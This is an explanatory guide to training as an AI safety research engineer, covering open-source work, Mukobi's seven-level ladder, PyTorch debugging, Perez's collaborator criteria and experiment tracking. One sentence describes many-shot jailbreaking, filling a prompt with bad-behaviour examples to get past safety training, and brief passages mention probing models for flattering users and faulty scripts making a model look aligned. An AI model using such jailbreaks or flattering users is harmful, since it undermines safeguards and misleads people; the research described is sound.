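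People who work alone in a notebook, a document that runs code in short blocks and shows the output beneath each, get plenty of practice at reproducing faults. They can also write tests, though few have a reason to. But because they wrote the code themselves, they never have to find their way through someone else's, work out why it was written that way, or defend a change to a reviewer. Nobody else's work depends on their code either. Gathara's remaining fix, by contrast, affected the maintainers of pyhf, a statistics library for particle physics. PyTorch raised an error on true-or-false values from newer versions of NumPy, and until PyTorch could handle them, the maintainers had to restrict their PyTorch users to older versions. The reimplementation projects that Olsson recommended leave the same gap in experience, which safety teams were still describing to interviewers in 2024 and 2025.

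### Open-source work as evidence of skill

The `astype` fix is a sensible place to begin, but it's much smaller than the pull request Jones had in mind, and someone who could write it might still fail his test. PyTorch's *Ultimate Guide to PyTorch Contributions* notes that most open-source contributors start with small improvements and take on larger ones as they get to know the project. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains open-source Python tools, warned hackathon participants that newcomers to open source would spend most of their time learning how to contribute rather than writing code. He thought this was worthwhile, partly because few academic labs teach these skills.

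Safety researchers' own tools offer easier first projects. BlueDot suggests that experienced software engineers spend 20 to 40 hours fixing two to five beginner-level issues in one of them. *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens* describes Anthony Duong's first open-source contribution, which he made to a library for studying what happens inside language models, during a four-week project on a BlueDot course in 2024. Another option is Inspect, a model-testing framework that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. AISI counted more than 50 contributors that year, including some from frontier labs and major safety organisations, so people who hire may see a newcomer's work there.

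A public pull request shows an employer the candidate's code, tests and replies to criticism, which reveal more than a certificate does. BlueDot's guide draws on conversations with several hiring managers who made offers to candidates, or moved them ahead faster, because of excellent projects. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, used the funding site Manifund to pay a developer called Anthony to work on Inspect, citing his work on three other open-source safety tools. Hobbhahn added another $10,000 after a good first month. But Anthony says in *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* that he had been doing the work unpaid for five months while he looked for long-term funding. These are success stories, and neither source gives the number of people who contributed and got nothing from it.

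A merged pull request has also become weaker evidence on its own, because a contributor can now leave much of the work to a coding agent, a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. Sometimes the maintainers use an agent to finish the contributor's work. In PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026), a maintainer describes an outside contributor's pull request that failed the automatic tests on a new version of Python. Anthropic's model Claude read the errors and the source files, then fixed the change in about four minutes by editing two files. The maintainers merged it without sending it back to the contributor, because that would have taken days. The contributor has a merged change to PyTorch but didn't do the last part of the debugging. At Anthropic, an agent was landing 65 per cent of one team's product-engineering pull requests by July 2026, according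 to the software developer Simon Willison.

An employer can therefore learn more from the discussion under a pull request than from the merge itself, provided the contributor wrote the replies. UK AISI requires coding agents working on Inspect Evals, its shared collection of tests, to open pull requests only as drafts and not to reply directly to human reviewers. If a user orders an agent to comment anyway, the agent must state that an AI wrote the comment.

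## The 2022 seven-level ladder: from Python to original experiments

Jones set a standard but didn't explain how to reach it. In September 2022, Gabriel Mukobi, a student who had founded the Stanford AI Alignment group, published *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*. It divides the path to a research-engineer job into seven levels, starting with learning Python.

For each level, Mukobi gives an objective, a few goals that measure it, and a list of courses, articles and exercises. Many of these resources overlap, so he tells readers to choose one or two of each kind.

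| Level | What the learner can do by the end | Main goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI safety fundamentals | Explain the basic arguments that advanced AI threatens human existence, and say how far they accept them | Finish an introductory reading group; write a reflection and get feedback on it |
| 2. Software engineering | Program in Python at the level of an introductory university course | Solve basic algorithm problems; put a personal project on GitHub; learn skills such as the command line, documentation and unit tests |
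| 3. Machine learning | Follow the mathematics and code some common models in a library such as PyTorch | Train and evaluate a simple network on a standard task, such as recognising handwritten digits |
| 4. Deep learning | Work in at least one sub-field, such as language, vision or reinforcement learning | Write the code that computes gradients from scratch; finish one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each |
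| 5. Transformers | Write a transformer from scratch and work with ones that other people trained | Fine-tune a published model; write BERT or GPT-2 and check it against published weights |
| 6. Reimplementing papers | Read a recent paper and efficiently implement its core technique | Reimplement the main contribution of five or more papers and evaluate the key results |
| 7. Original experiments | Think of new research questions and ways to test them | Write down five or more concrete questions; do safety research and publish or share it |

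At level 3, Mukobi lists courses in calculus, probability and linear algebra before any machine learning. But he thinks many engineers can stop after the first few sections of each, because libraries now calculate gradients automatically.

At level 6, Mukobi tells readers to start applying for jobs if they haven't already. One reader remarked that the guide seemed to be for people who would carry out a company's existing agenda, not people who wanted to find a better one. Mukobi mostly agreed, and thought many people could get hired as research engineers before doing anything on level 7. The first six levels therefore prepare readers for the job he had in mind, while the seventh is closer to the work of Rogers-Smith's research leads.

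### What the guide rests on

Mukobi described his confidence as "mid-to-high". He planned to become a research engineer but wasn't one yet, and he hadn't done everything on his list. Most of it came from other career guides and conversations with people working on AI safety. He credits Rogers-Smith's guide and the teaching material from Redwood's bootcamp, and he assigns Olsson's 2018 guide as reading at level 6. The ladder therefore adds little independent support for the advice it shares with these sources.

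For level 6, Mukobi spoke to research scientists or engineers at most of the organisations then running safety experiments, including Redwood, Anthropic, DeepMind and four smaller ones. They all told him that being able to read a recent paper and implement it efficiently is a sign of a strong candidate, and that practising this builds useful skills. This is broader evidence than the earlier rules of thumb had, since those came from one or two hiring teams. But Mukobi doesn't say how many people he spoke to, and nobody he cites had compared learners who reimplemented papers with learners who did something else.

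He also warns that the guide is "kind of fake", because real learning doesn't divide into levels. He recommends returning to earlier levels often and leaving a topic when spending more time on it is no longer worthwhile. He advises people to try several sub-fields up to level 5 and settle on one between levels 6 and 7, since those who specialise too early may pick an area that bores them or that their preferred employers don't need.

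Mukobi thinks anyone who works through the guide alone has a high chance of failing for lack of support, even if they have the ability. He suggests finding a mentor and a few people to study with. Two study partners could agree, for example, that whoever hasn't read and taken notes on a paper by Monday owes the other $20.

### The hours, and the order

Mukobi's "very rough estimate" is that each level takes at least 100 to 200 hours of focused work, or 700 to 1,400 hours for all seven. He says that would take 16 to 32 months at 10 hours a week. At 40 hours a week, it would take four to eight months.

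The total depends on an uncertain estimate for each level. Mukobi added "at least" to that estimate after a newcomer commented that they had spent two or three times that long on the first two levels and still weren't comfortable. He replied that he had meant to describe a very efficient way of learning the most useful part of the material. If every level took three times his estimate, the ladder would take four to eight years at 10 hours a week.

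The time estimate for Level 6 is the least certain. Mukobi originally allowed 10 to 20 hours to reproduce each paper, or 50 to 100 hours for five, which fits a level of 100 to 200 hours if half the time goes to reading. But a reader pointed out that DeepMind's rule of thumb allowed a few hundred hours for one typical paper. Mukobi answered that his figure was "mostly a made-up number" and probably too low, and he deleted it. He had good reason not to give a new one, because the time depends on the paper and how much of it is reproduced. A new training algorithm needs many test runs, while a method for examining a finished model may need no training at all. Reproducing a paper's most important graph also takes far less time than reproducing everything in it.

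However, he kept the estimate for the whole level. At 200 hours each, five papers would take 1,000 hours, more than his lower figure for all seven levels. At Ziegler's 2018 pace, five algorithms would take 80 to 400 hours, assuming eight-hour days.

Some of the recommended resources also teach less per hour than others. One learner worked through a free data analysis course from Mukobi's level 2 list and found that it was mostly videos, with exercises that already contained the answers. The final projects required a linear-regression function that the videos hadn't covered. A machine-learning engineer had a similar complaint about level 3, where Mukobi's only resource for basic calculus is a series of videos. They doubted that anyone could learn calculus without doing exercises.

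Readers disagreed with the order too. One who hires engineers would have moved safety fundamentals from level 1 to level 4 or 5. They were happy to hire people who were good at machine learning but rusty on safety, because safety is much easier to pick up on the job. Mukobi replied that this level had no natural place in the sequence and "kind of happens all the time". He kept it at the start so that beginners could find out whether the arguments convinced them before they put in hundreds of hours. Another guide, *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, also starts with safety, on the grounds that hiring managers don't care how good engineers are if they don't care about any of the issues. A beginner could satisfy both views by doing a short course of reading on safety first and putting most of their effort into technical work.

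Few people would work through the levels one at a time. One reader, who had learned software engineering years earlier, was working on levels 1, 3 and 4 at once. They had planned to go straight from reinforcement-learning projects to reimplementing papers, but after reading the guide they wondered whether to learn about transformers first. Mukobi thought they could plausibly skip transformers and still become employable, as Ziegler had, but noted that new reinforcement-learning papers increasingly used transformers.

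### PyTorch fluency: shapes, gradients and the training loop

The ladder is strongest on PyTorch. Levels 3, 4 and 5 each teach part of it, and most of what the learner writes at those levels has a known correct answer.

PyTorch stores numbers in tensors, which are grids with any number of dimensions. A tensor's shape is its size in each dimension. If a network sorts pictures into ten classes, its output for a batch of 128 pictures has the shape (128, 10), with one row for each picture and one column for each class. Much of the work in writing a network is keeping track of shapes, and a fluent engineer can give the shape of every tensor in a program before running it.

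PyTorch can subtract one tensor from another even if their shapes differ. It lines up their dimensions from the right and treats any missing dimension as having size 1. Where one tensor has size 1 and the other is larger, it repeats the smaller one to fit. Programmers call this broadcasting. It is convenient for tasks such as subtracting one average from a whole batch, but it can also let code with a mistake run without an error.

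Suppose a network predicts one number for each of three houses. It outputs 1, 2 and 3 as a column with the shape (3, 1). The true values are also 1, 2 and 3, but the programmer has stored them as a plain list with the shape (3). Every prediction is correct, so the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences, should be 0.

PyTorch treats the list as a single row with the shape (1, 3). It then repeats the column three times across and the row three times down, and subtracts every target from every prediction. The squared differences form a grid:

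| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prediction 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The three differences that matter are on the diagonal, and they are all 0. But the squares of all nine differences add up to 12, so the program reports an error of 12/9, or about 1.33.

Training with this loss would make a perfect network worse. The loss compares each prediction with all three targets, so it is lowest when every prediction equals their average, 2. The slope of the loss for a prediction *p* is ⅔(*p* − 2), which is −0.67 for the first house and +0.67 for the third. Gradient descent therefore raises the first prediction and lowers the third until the network answers 2 for every house, and the loss falls from 1.33 to 0.67. On a plot this looks like ordinary learning that has levelled off, and someone who saw only the plot might conclude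 that the houses were hard to price.

Karpathy's test of overfitting one small batch would expose the error, because the loss could never go below 0.67. A quicker check is to feed the loss function predictions that equal the targets and confirm that it returns 0. This is a unit test, a short program that checks one piece of code, which Mukobi introduces at level 2. Removing the extra dimension with `predictions.squeeze(1)` fixes the error, and adding a line that stops the program when the two shapes differ will prevent a repeat. PyTorch's function for mean squared error prints a warning about mismatched shapes, but plain subtraction doesn't.

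**Autograd** is the part of PyTorch that calculates gradients. It records each operation as the program computes the loss, then works backwards through the record and multiplies the slopes together, following the chain rule of calculus. For example, a model with one parameter *w* might predict *wx*. If *w* is 2, *x* is 3 and the target is 5, the prediction is 6 and the squared error is 1. The slope of the error with respect to the prediction is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2, and the slope of the prediction with respect to *w* is *x*, or 3, so the gradient is 2 × 3 = 6. With a learning rate of 0.05, the training step changes *w* to 2 − 0.05 × 6 = 1.7. The prediction is now 5.1, and the error has fallen to 0.01.

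At level 4, Mukobi has learners write this machinery themselves. The options include micrograd, a very small version that Karpathy builds on video, and MiniTorch, a set of exercises for rebuilding the core of PyTorch. Someone who has written an autograd is more likely to notice a missing gradient, like the one in Ziegler's entropy bonus, even though few engineers will ever need their own.

For each batch, a training loop runs the model, computes the loss, clears the old gradients, calculates new ones and updates the parameters. Clearing the gradients is easy to forget, but PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous one unless the programmer resets it. In the example above, the correct second gradient is 2 × (5.1 − 5) × 3 = 0.6, which moves *w* to 1.67 and the prediction to 5.01. Without the reset, PyTorch uses 6 + 0.6 = 6.6. The step then moves *w* to 1.37 and the prediction to 4.11,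 and the error rises from 0.01 to 0.79. The program prints no message, so the engineer may well blame the learning rate.

### A transformer checked against published weights

At level 5, the learner implements GPT-2 or BERT, an early Google language model, in PyTorch or JAX, a similar Google library. The learner then loads the original developers' published weights and checks that the code produces the same results as a reference version.

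Attention, the central operation in a transformer, combines information from different positions in the text. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To compare a token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, the network multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. It divides each result by the square root of the key's length and converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. If a token has a score of 0 for the token before it and 1.10 for itself, the weights are 25 and 75 per cent.

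In the smallest GPT-2, each layer computes attention 12 times in parallel, in units called heads. Within each head, every token has a query and a key, each a list of 64 numbers. For a batch of 8 texts of 10 tokens each, the queries and keys each have the shape (8, 12, 10, 64). The scores have the shape (8, 12, 10, 10), because each token has a score for every token in its text, including itself. The program sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before turning scores into weights, so that the network can't use the token it is supposed to predict.

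Attention code can be wrong even when every tensor has the right shape. If the learner forgets to divide the scores by 8, the square root of 64, the two scores in the example become 0 and 8.8, and the second token gets nearly 100 per cent of the weight instead of 75. A network trained from scratch with this mistake might still learn something. But once the learner loads the published weights, the mistake is immediately obvious because the outputs differ from the reference.

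Loading the weights can also go wrong. Hugging Face, which distributes models and a popular library for running them, stores many of GPT-2's weight matrices with rows and columns swapped relative to PyTorch's standard layer. If the learner forgets to swap them back, PyTorch raises an error for a 768 by 2,304 matrix because its shape is wrong. But one matrix in each attention layer is 768 by 768, so PyTorch accepts it either way round. A learner who swaps only the matrices that caused errors gets a model that loads but writes nonsense.

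To find such a fault, the learner gives both programs the same tokens and compares the outputs of each layer. The first layer where they differ by more than rounding error is the place to look. This is the line-by-line comparison with working code that Olsson recommended, but without the wait for a training run. A learner can test a GPT-2 with published weights in seconds on an ordinary laptop.

Mukobi would also accept a model that generates "interesting outputs", which is a much easier test. A transformer with a small error can still write fluent sentences, so matching numbers are better evidence that the implementation is correct.

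Neither test covers training, because published weights are already trained. A common mistake in training is to compare the prediction at each position with the token at that position instead of the next one. The model can see that token, so it learns to copy its input and the loss drops almost to zero. At the same level, Mukobi has learners fine-tune a published model, which gives some practice with training, but Hugging Face's library can run the training loop for them. Someone who wants the full skill should write that loop by hand at least once.

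### Skills without a level

The ladder builds only one of the roadmaps' five recurring skills step by step, which is PyTorch fluency. It covers debugging mainly through reading. Mukobi lists Karpathy's recipe at levels 4 and 6 and Rahtz's account at level 6, but no level has a debugging goal. Learners must debug to finish the projects, so they will probably develop the skill anyway, but they could reach level 7 without ever predicting a starting loss or overfitting a single batch.

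The ladder barely covers GPU and cluster use. Level 4 lists two introductory cloud computing courses under "Additional Resources". Mukobi added the courses after a reader pointed out that people may need to train models too large for their own machine or for Google's free notebooks. None of the ladder's goals involves renting a GPU, splitting a model across several GPUs or submitting a job to a shared cluster.

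The ladder includes some preparation for working in large codebases. Level 2 covers Git, unit tests and a tutorial on making a first open-source contribution. After that, learners work in small repositories of their own. Karpathy's minGPT, one of the programs Mukobi suggests for comparison, is deliberately small enough to read in one sitting. Another reader suggested that a pull request to a popular machine-learning library might belong at level 6. They thought it might take more effort than reimplementing a paper, because the change has to fit into somebody else's tool. No level has an equivalent of Jones's test, the closest thing to a hiring standard that Anthropic had published.

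The ladder has no goal or resource list for experiment tracking. Someone who reimplements five papers, trying four settings for each and three seeds per setting, will have done 60 runs by the end of level 6, but keeping a record of them isn't part of any level. Tracking software has existed for years, and learners could start using it with their first network at level 3.

A person working alone on projects of 10 to 20 hours can manage without the missing skills, but needs them once colleagues have to read the code or the runs need more than one machine. Mukobi was a student who had not yet held the job, which may explain the gap. A learner can fill part of it by doing the level 6 projects in a shared repository, having a friend review each change and keeping a record of every run.

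### Mukobi's advice two years later

By July 2024 Mukobi put less weight on courses. In *ML Safety Research Advice*, written as Gabe M (2024), he still listed his ladder among the curricula that "seem good", next to ARENA, a programme that teaches machine-learning engineering for safety work. But he warned readers to "beware of studying too much" and advised them to learn the fundamentals from one or two classes, then do many manageable research projects with talented collaborators or a mentor. He also advised people who replicate papers to aim for the key results and not spend time on all the experiments.

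Mukobi also included a 12-hour plan for learning the technical basics, for people who already know some programming, calculus and linear algebra. It has five hours on linear algebra and neural networks, three on how networks compute gradients, and four on transformers. Most of it is video, including two and a half hours in which Karpathy builds micrograd and two in which he builds a small GPT. The plan covers some of the material in levels 3 to 5, for which Mukobi estimates 300 to 600 hours. Twelve hours is enough to follow a conversation about transformers, but watching someone write one doesn't necessarily teach a person to do it, a point Mukobi makes about books and videos in general.

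Mukobi had also come to expect machine-learning engineering skills to matter less as AI systems got better at writing code, and said that AI tools already wrote a significant fraction of his own. A friend of his who hadn't studied computer science won a place in 2023 at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, for their ideas about AI risk. The friend had GPT-4 write most of the code for their experiments and did very well. This is one person, and the programme had selected them, so the example shows only that a weak programmer could sometimes succeed by 2023. Mukobi still thought people needed to understand deep learning to decide which experiments to run.

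*ML Safety Research Advice* partly fills the gap in experiment tracking. Mukobi recommends keeping a lab notebook with the day's priorities, the hypotheses, what the researcher did and why, the results, and what they mean. The notebook resembles Rahtz's log and preserves the reasoning behind a run, which tracking software records only if someone types it in. It doesn't replace an automatic record of code versions and settings.

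A reader asked how to find the collaborators and mentors this plan depends on. Mukobi suggested fellow students, research fellowships such as MATS, online forums and local AI safety groups. But fellowships are selective, and learners outside a university or a large city have fewer of the other options. The ladder may suit these learners better because they can start it alone.

Mukobi now describes his field as technical AI governance and safety, and he wrote in 2024 that governance work might do more good than the research his advice covered. So his career doesn't show whether the ladder leads to a research-engineer job.

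### One engineer's account of the cost

A software developer who started on the same path in 2022 later published a list of their mistakes and successes. They already had several years of senior experience, so they could have skipped level 2. They allowed about six months for the change and hoped to join an AI lab as a research engineer by the end of the year.

It took much longer. They got funding from Open Philanthropy and completed a machine-learning safety bootcamp that paid a stipend, but they still had no stable income and weren't sure the work suited them. In the summer of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they emigrated while trying to study. They read English too slowly to get through the material, and came to think that keeping up with the field requires reading 200 to 300 words a minute. They also spent too long on AI safety theory, reading a standard curriculum and taking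 notes, when they were clearly better suited to engineering.

In 2023 they spent 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on one project that began at AI Safety Camp, where teams do research together. That is about ten hours a week, the pace Mukobi assumed, and the total is between a third and two-thirds of his estimate for the entire ladder. The team got a paper into a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, but the developer thinks they should have published what they had when the camp ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results.

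The developer sent two proposals for evaluations to a bounty programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute, spending a few hours on each. The institute accepted both, and the developer built one of the evaluations in about three weeks and received the bounty. They rate this above their time in MATS and ARENA, which took far longer. They say it proves that moving quickly is worthwhile in a field where a few people receive most of the rewards, but one person's success isn't enough to prove that. The training programmes may also have given them the skills to write the proposals.

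The successes they list for 2023 and 2024 don't include a job at a lab. War, emigration and a second language make their case unusual, and someone with a steady income might have moved faster. Even so, an experienced developer with a grant and places on several selective programmes was still working independently two years into a plan that was meant to take six months. They would now look for a structured programme first, choose projects of one or two months approved by a senior researcher, and split their time 60/40 between theory and practice instead of spending 90 per cent of it on theory.

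## Perez's criteria for collaborators: speed and experiment tracking

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, supervises the kind of project this developer wished they had started with. He also works with people outside the company, including MATS participants. His *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, published in February 2024, lists what his strong collaborators tend to do well and gives each item a rough weight.

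| Criterion | Weight | What doing well looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Perez and the collaborator agree on an idea one day, and the next day the collaborator reports whether it worked |
| Getting things to work | 25% | They find out why a method fails, fix it, and choose good next steps between weekly meetings |
| Project direction | 20% | They pick well-motivated questions from day to day (10%) and notice when a different direction would be better (10%) |
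| Communication | 5% | Other people understand their messages and plots with very few follow-up questions |
| Other | 5% | They help teammates, take feedback well and point out what the team could improve |

Perez calls the first two rows, which add up to 70 per cent, "getting ideas to work quickly". He wants people to produce more results each week than they can cover in an hour's meeting with him. He also gives credit to people who notice they are going slowly and ask for help at once.

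Judgement counts for more than the 20 per cent given to project direction, because it also affects other criteria. Perez includes designing the smallest experiment that would test an idea under speed, and predicting which ideas will succeed under getting things to work. Both are part of research taste, so a fast programmer who ran the wrong experiments would lose marks in each of the first three rows.

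Perez limits the weights to his own field, experiments on how language models behave, and excludes interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. He also varies the weights by person, counting execution more heavily on someone's first project because he has usually chosen the direction himself. He says it took him five years of research to meet some of the criteria, but he thinks most people could do well on them after 6 to 18 months of trying. He works with people he or a selective programme has chosen, so a beginner may need longer.

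The list is partly evidence of what safety teams want, because Perez, unlike Mukobi, chooses his collaborators. But Perez describes what he wants once a project is under way, and he doesn't say that Anthropic gives these criteria the same weight in hiring. He also wrote the list before coding agents could do most of the implementation. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* now tells people on 30-hour projects to leave all their coding to agents.

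### Trying the cheapest version first

Perez has a fixed order for getting a model to do something new, and advises skipping a step only for a very strong reason. Suppose a team wants a model to write questions that reveal whether other models flatter their users. The team would try these methods in turn:

1. Ask for the questions in an ordinary chat window. Someone sends 10 to 100 messages to several models and makes the instructions more explicit after each mistake. This takes minutes or hours and needs no code.
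2. Add between one and ten ideal questions to the prompt. Someone has to write them first.
3. Fill the prompt with examples from a labelled dataset. The team has to find or make the dataset, and every request costs more because the model reads all the examples each time.
4. Use best-of-N sampling, which means generating N answers and keeping the one that another model scores highest. The team now pays for N answers and N scores to get one question.
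5. Fine-tune the model on good examples. This needs training data, a training run and some trial and error with settings such as the learning rate.
6. Use reinforcement learning. The model has to generate and score answers throughout training, the code is more complicated, and each experiment takes longer. Perez calls this "generally a last resort".

Best-of-N works well when a model only sometimes produces what the team wants. If one question in ten is good, a batch of 8 contains at least one good question 57 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and a batch of 100 almost always does. But the scorer has to be able to identify the good questions. The scorer is often a preference model, which learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Perez warns that its scores only make sense when it compares answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N does this, but averaging the raw scores over many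 different prompts would give a number with no clear meaning.

Best-of-N is also a quick way to test a reward before using it for reinforcement learning, because the team can see what kind of output scores highest without training a model. If the highest-scoring questions are just the longest, the team can fix the reward before spending days training a model to write long questions.

For fine-tuning, Perez advises checking that the loss on held-out examples is better than chance, and watching accuracy as well as loss. Accuracy can improve while the loss gets worse. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, gets 60 per cent right and always gives its choice a probability of 60 per cent. Its average loss is 0.67, slightly better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. After more training it gets 80 per cent right, but gives every choice a probability of 99 per cent. Each mistake now adds so much to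 the loss that the average rises to 0.93. An engineer would need both measures to see that the model had become more accurate but also overconfident.

Perez follows the advice of Jacob Steinhardt, another machine-learning researcher, to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. He claims that careful early tests can yield at least ten times as much information per hour, though he gives no measurements. Starting with such tests suits questions about whether a model can do something, but it is less useful when training is itself the subject. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, had to fine-tune their models because they were studying an effect of fine-tuning.

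### Finishing by the next morning

Once a project is under way, Perez wants frequent experiments to take no more than about 16 hours. An engineer can then start one in the evening, read the results in the morning, and spend the day planning and writing the next experiment. A 16-hour run that starts at 6 p.m. ends at 10 a.m., which leaves eight hours to prepare the next one before evening. A 20-hour run ends at 2 p.m., which leaves four. If that isn't enough time, the machine is idle overnight and the team gets a result every second day.

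Perez suggests shortening runs by, for example, using a smaller model, training fewer parameters with LoRA, shortening the prompt or generating less text. He also suggests cutting the test set to 1,000 examples, or even 300. He wouldn't normally go below 300, the smallest number that gave clean trends in some of his experiments for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

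Whether 300 questions are enough depends on the size of the effect. If two models each answer a separate set of 300 questions and get about half right, their scores have to differ by roughly 8 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions each, they have to differ by about 4 points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,800 questions each. A small test set is therefore good for finding large effects quickly, but a null result from one is only weak evidence against small effects.

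### De-risk mode and extended project mode

*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, published by John Hughes and Perez on 20 January 2025, describes the tools and habits behind this speed. Hughes, an independent researcher whom Perez had mentored at MATS, wrote most of it. Much of the guide is about software, such as the Cursor code editor and RunPod, which rents out GPUs. Its most useful idea for a learner is that a project has two modes, which need different engineering standards.

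In de-risk mode, the engineer tries to find out quickly whether an idea is worth pursuing. They work in a notebook, copy and paste freely, and write little documentation. Perez spends about 75 per cent of his time in this mode. He first tested many-shot jailbreaking in a notebook of about 50 lines. This technique fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour to get past a model's safety training.

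In extended project mode, the engineer moves the code into scripts and modules, writes tests, and sends changes to colleagues for review. Hughes and Perez advise switching once early results look promising and the project needs a lot of computing power or several people. By then, a bug may force the team to repeat days or weeks of runs. Some projects start in this mode because they can't run without substantial infrastructure.

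The move often exposes mistakes. A notebook lets people run blocks of code in any order, and keeps a block's results in memory even after the block is deleted. For example, an engineer might filter a dataset, delete the filtering code and keep using the filtered data. Anyone who restarts the notebook and runs the remaining code will then get a different answer, because the data is no longer filtered.

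In extended project mode, Hughes and Perez want all the main contributors to look at changes to core code, but they often approve their own pull requests when these contain only notebooks and scripts for one experiment. They recommend keeping pull requests small, since reviewers rarely check a huge one properly, and merging them quickly so that everyone runs the same code. They also save each model response as it arrives, so that someone can stop a run, change a setting and continue without paying for the same responses twice.

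Apollo Research's engineering guide describes a similar pair of modes, "individual sprint mode" and "standard mode". Hughes and Perez chose other names because much of their research stays in de-risk mode for a long time, and "sprint" suggests a short period. Apollo Research's *Sample project* applies the company's engineering practices to a beginner's exercise, training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The settings are in a file separate from the code. One command checks formatting and data types, another runs the quick tests, and a third runs both the quick and slow tests. Anyone who starts a project from this template also has to list who may see the project.

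### What to record for each run

Perez asks junior collaborators to post an update after every full day of work. He says that one or two missing details about how an experiment ran often make the results impossible to interpret, and he may not see the clarification for another 12 hours. For a paper, those details may be needed much later. Perez allows two to four weeks or more for writing one, partly because the writing reveals which experiments are missing, and reviewers may ask for others months later. The engineer then has to repeat an old run with one thing changed.

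A useful record has at least six parts:

- The **commit** is the identifier that Git gives to a saved version of the code. It doesn't cover edits that nobody has saved to Git, so the engineer should commit them before the run or store a copy of the code.
- The **configuration** is every setting someone could have chosen differently, such as the exact model version, the learning rate, the prompt, and the model and instructions used for scoring.
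- The **seed** belongs in the record too, although models behind an API can give different answers to the same request even when the seed is the same.
- The **data version** identifies the examples themselves. A filename isn't enough, because someone can change a file and keep its name. A checksum, a short code that a program calculates from the contents, changes when the file does.
- The **outputs** are the individual answers as well as the average score. Hughes and Perez save them with their inputs and settings in one file, with one line for each answer.
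- The **cost** is the time, money and GPU hours that the run used.

A commenter on the guide recommends estimating a run's cost and speed beforehand and comparing the estimate with the first few minutes of the run. A large difference can mean that the program is using the wrong chip or paying again for answers it has already saved. The commenter also lists ways that code can behave differently under the same recorded settings. For instance, Python's built-in `hash` function can give different values each time a program starts, so a program that uses it to divide the data may produce a different split on each run.

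Weights & Biases, a commercial tracking service, is most useful for comparing training runs. The engineer's script sends it configuration and measurements, and the website draws the curves and lets people sort and filter runs by any setting. Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework, is better for reading what a model wrote. It saves a log of each evaluation with the task, the model and every sample, and its viewer shows the Git version. Engineers can turn a folder of logs into a table with one row per evaluation or one per answer, as UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* explains. According to UK AISI, Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation framework after trying Inspect for three months.

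Neither tool records why someone ran an experiment. Hughes and Perez keep that in a shared table in Notion, a note-taking program, with columns for the experiment's name, tags, people, status and last update. Each row opens a page where the team puts plots and thoughts, however messy. They also give each experiment its own folder in the code, whose name starts with the date, and number the scripts in the order they ran. Marin, an open project that trains language models, asks contributors to add a prediction to the shared record. A team that writes down its prediction first is less likely to believe later that it expected the result all along.

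Even a modest sweep, a set of runs that tries different settings systematically, produces many entries. Four learning rates with three seeds each make 12 training runs, and testing each model adds another 12 entries. Weights & Biases has several labels for organizing these entries. A group collects runs with a shared purpose, and a job type separates training from testing. If the engineer puts the three seeds for each learning rate in one group, the plot can show four average curves instead of 12 overlapping ones. Tags suit labels that people add by hand, such as "baseline" or "used in the paper".

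Weights & Biases' help pages conflict on whether users can group runs by tag. *How can I categorize runs without the Group feature?* suggests that they can. According to another page, they can't, because a run can have several tags, and the page recommends adding the value to the configuration instead. Using the configuration is safer for anything the team may want to average over.

### Six runs and a missing commit

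Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model refuses harmful requests more reliably when its training examples explain each refusal. On Monday night, they fine-tune three copies of the model on refusals without explanations, each with a different random seed. On Tuesday night, they fine-tune three more on refusals with explanations, using the same seeds. Every copy answers the same 1,000 harmful requests, and another language model marks each answer as harmful or not.

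On Tuesday afternoon, a colleague improves the scorer's instructions so that answers that repeat the request in detail before refusing no longer count as harmful. The engineer downloads the latest code before starting the second set of runs and records the training data, seed and score of each run, but not the commit.

| Run | Training data | Seed | Harmful answers recorded | Scorer (not recorded) | Harmful answers under the new scorer |
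|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain refusals | 1 | 18.2% | Old | 11.9% |
| 2 | Plain refusals | 2 | 17.5% | Old | 11.2% |
| 3 | Plain refusals | 3 | 18.9% | Old | 12.6% |
| 4 | With explanations | 1 | 12.1% | New | 12.1% |
| 5 | With explanations | 2 | 11.6% | New | 11.6% |
| 6 | With explanations | 3 | 12.3% | New | 12.3% |

Under the same scorer, harmful answers average 11.9 per cent without explanations and 12.0 per cent with them, so the explanations made no measurable difference. The recorded averages are 18.2 and 12.0 per cent, and the engineer wrongly concludes from them that explanations cut harmful answers by a third. The recorded difference appears in all three seeds and is too large to be chance, but it comes from using different scorers.

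More seeds wouldn't have helped, because every run on Monday used the old scorer and every run on Tuesday used the new one. Grouping the runs by training data would have made the false result look more convincing. If the engineer had recorded the commit for each run, they would have seen that it changed exactly when the training data did.

How much work it takes to fix the mistake depends on what else they saved. If they kept the answers, they can run the new scorer on Monday's 3,000 answers without retraining. If they kept only the percentages, they have to generate the answers again, and if they also deleted the trained models, they have to repeat all three training runs.

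### When speed makes results fragile

Perez tells collaborators to favour speed heavily over code quality, and to improve the code when its faults significantly slow the project. This is a sensible way to avoid building software nobody needs, but it won't catch a mistake like the changed scorer, which didn't slow the project and, if anything, let the engineer finish early with a good result.

Liu warns in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* that a faulty evaluation script can make a model look aligned without any visible error. Hughes and Perez say code review has found many bugs in their own projects, but they recommend it mainly for extended project mode, and they put their advice to save the commit under the same heading. An engineer working alone on six quick runs could follow their guide and still make the mistake in the example.

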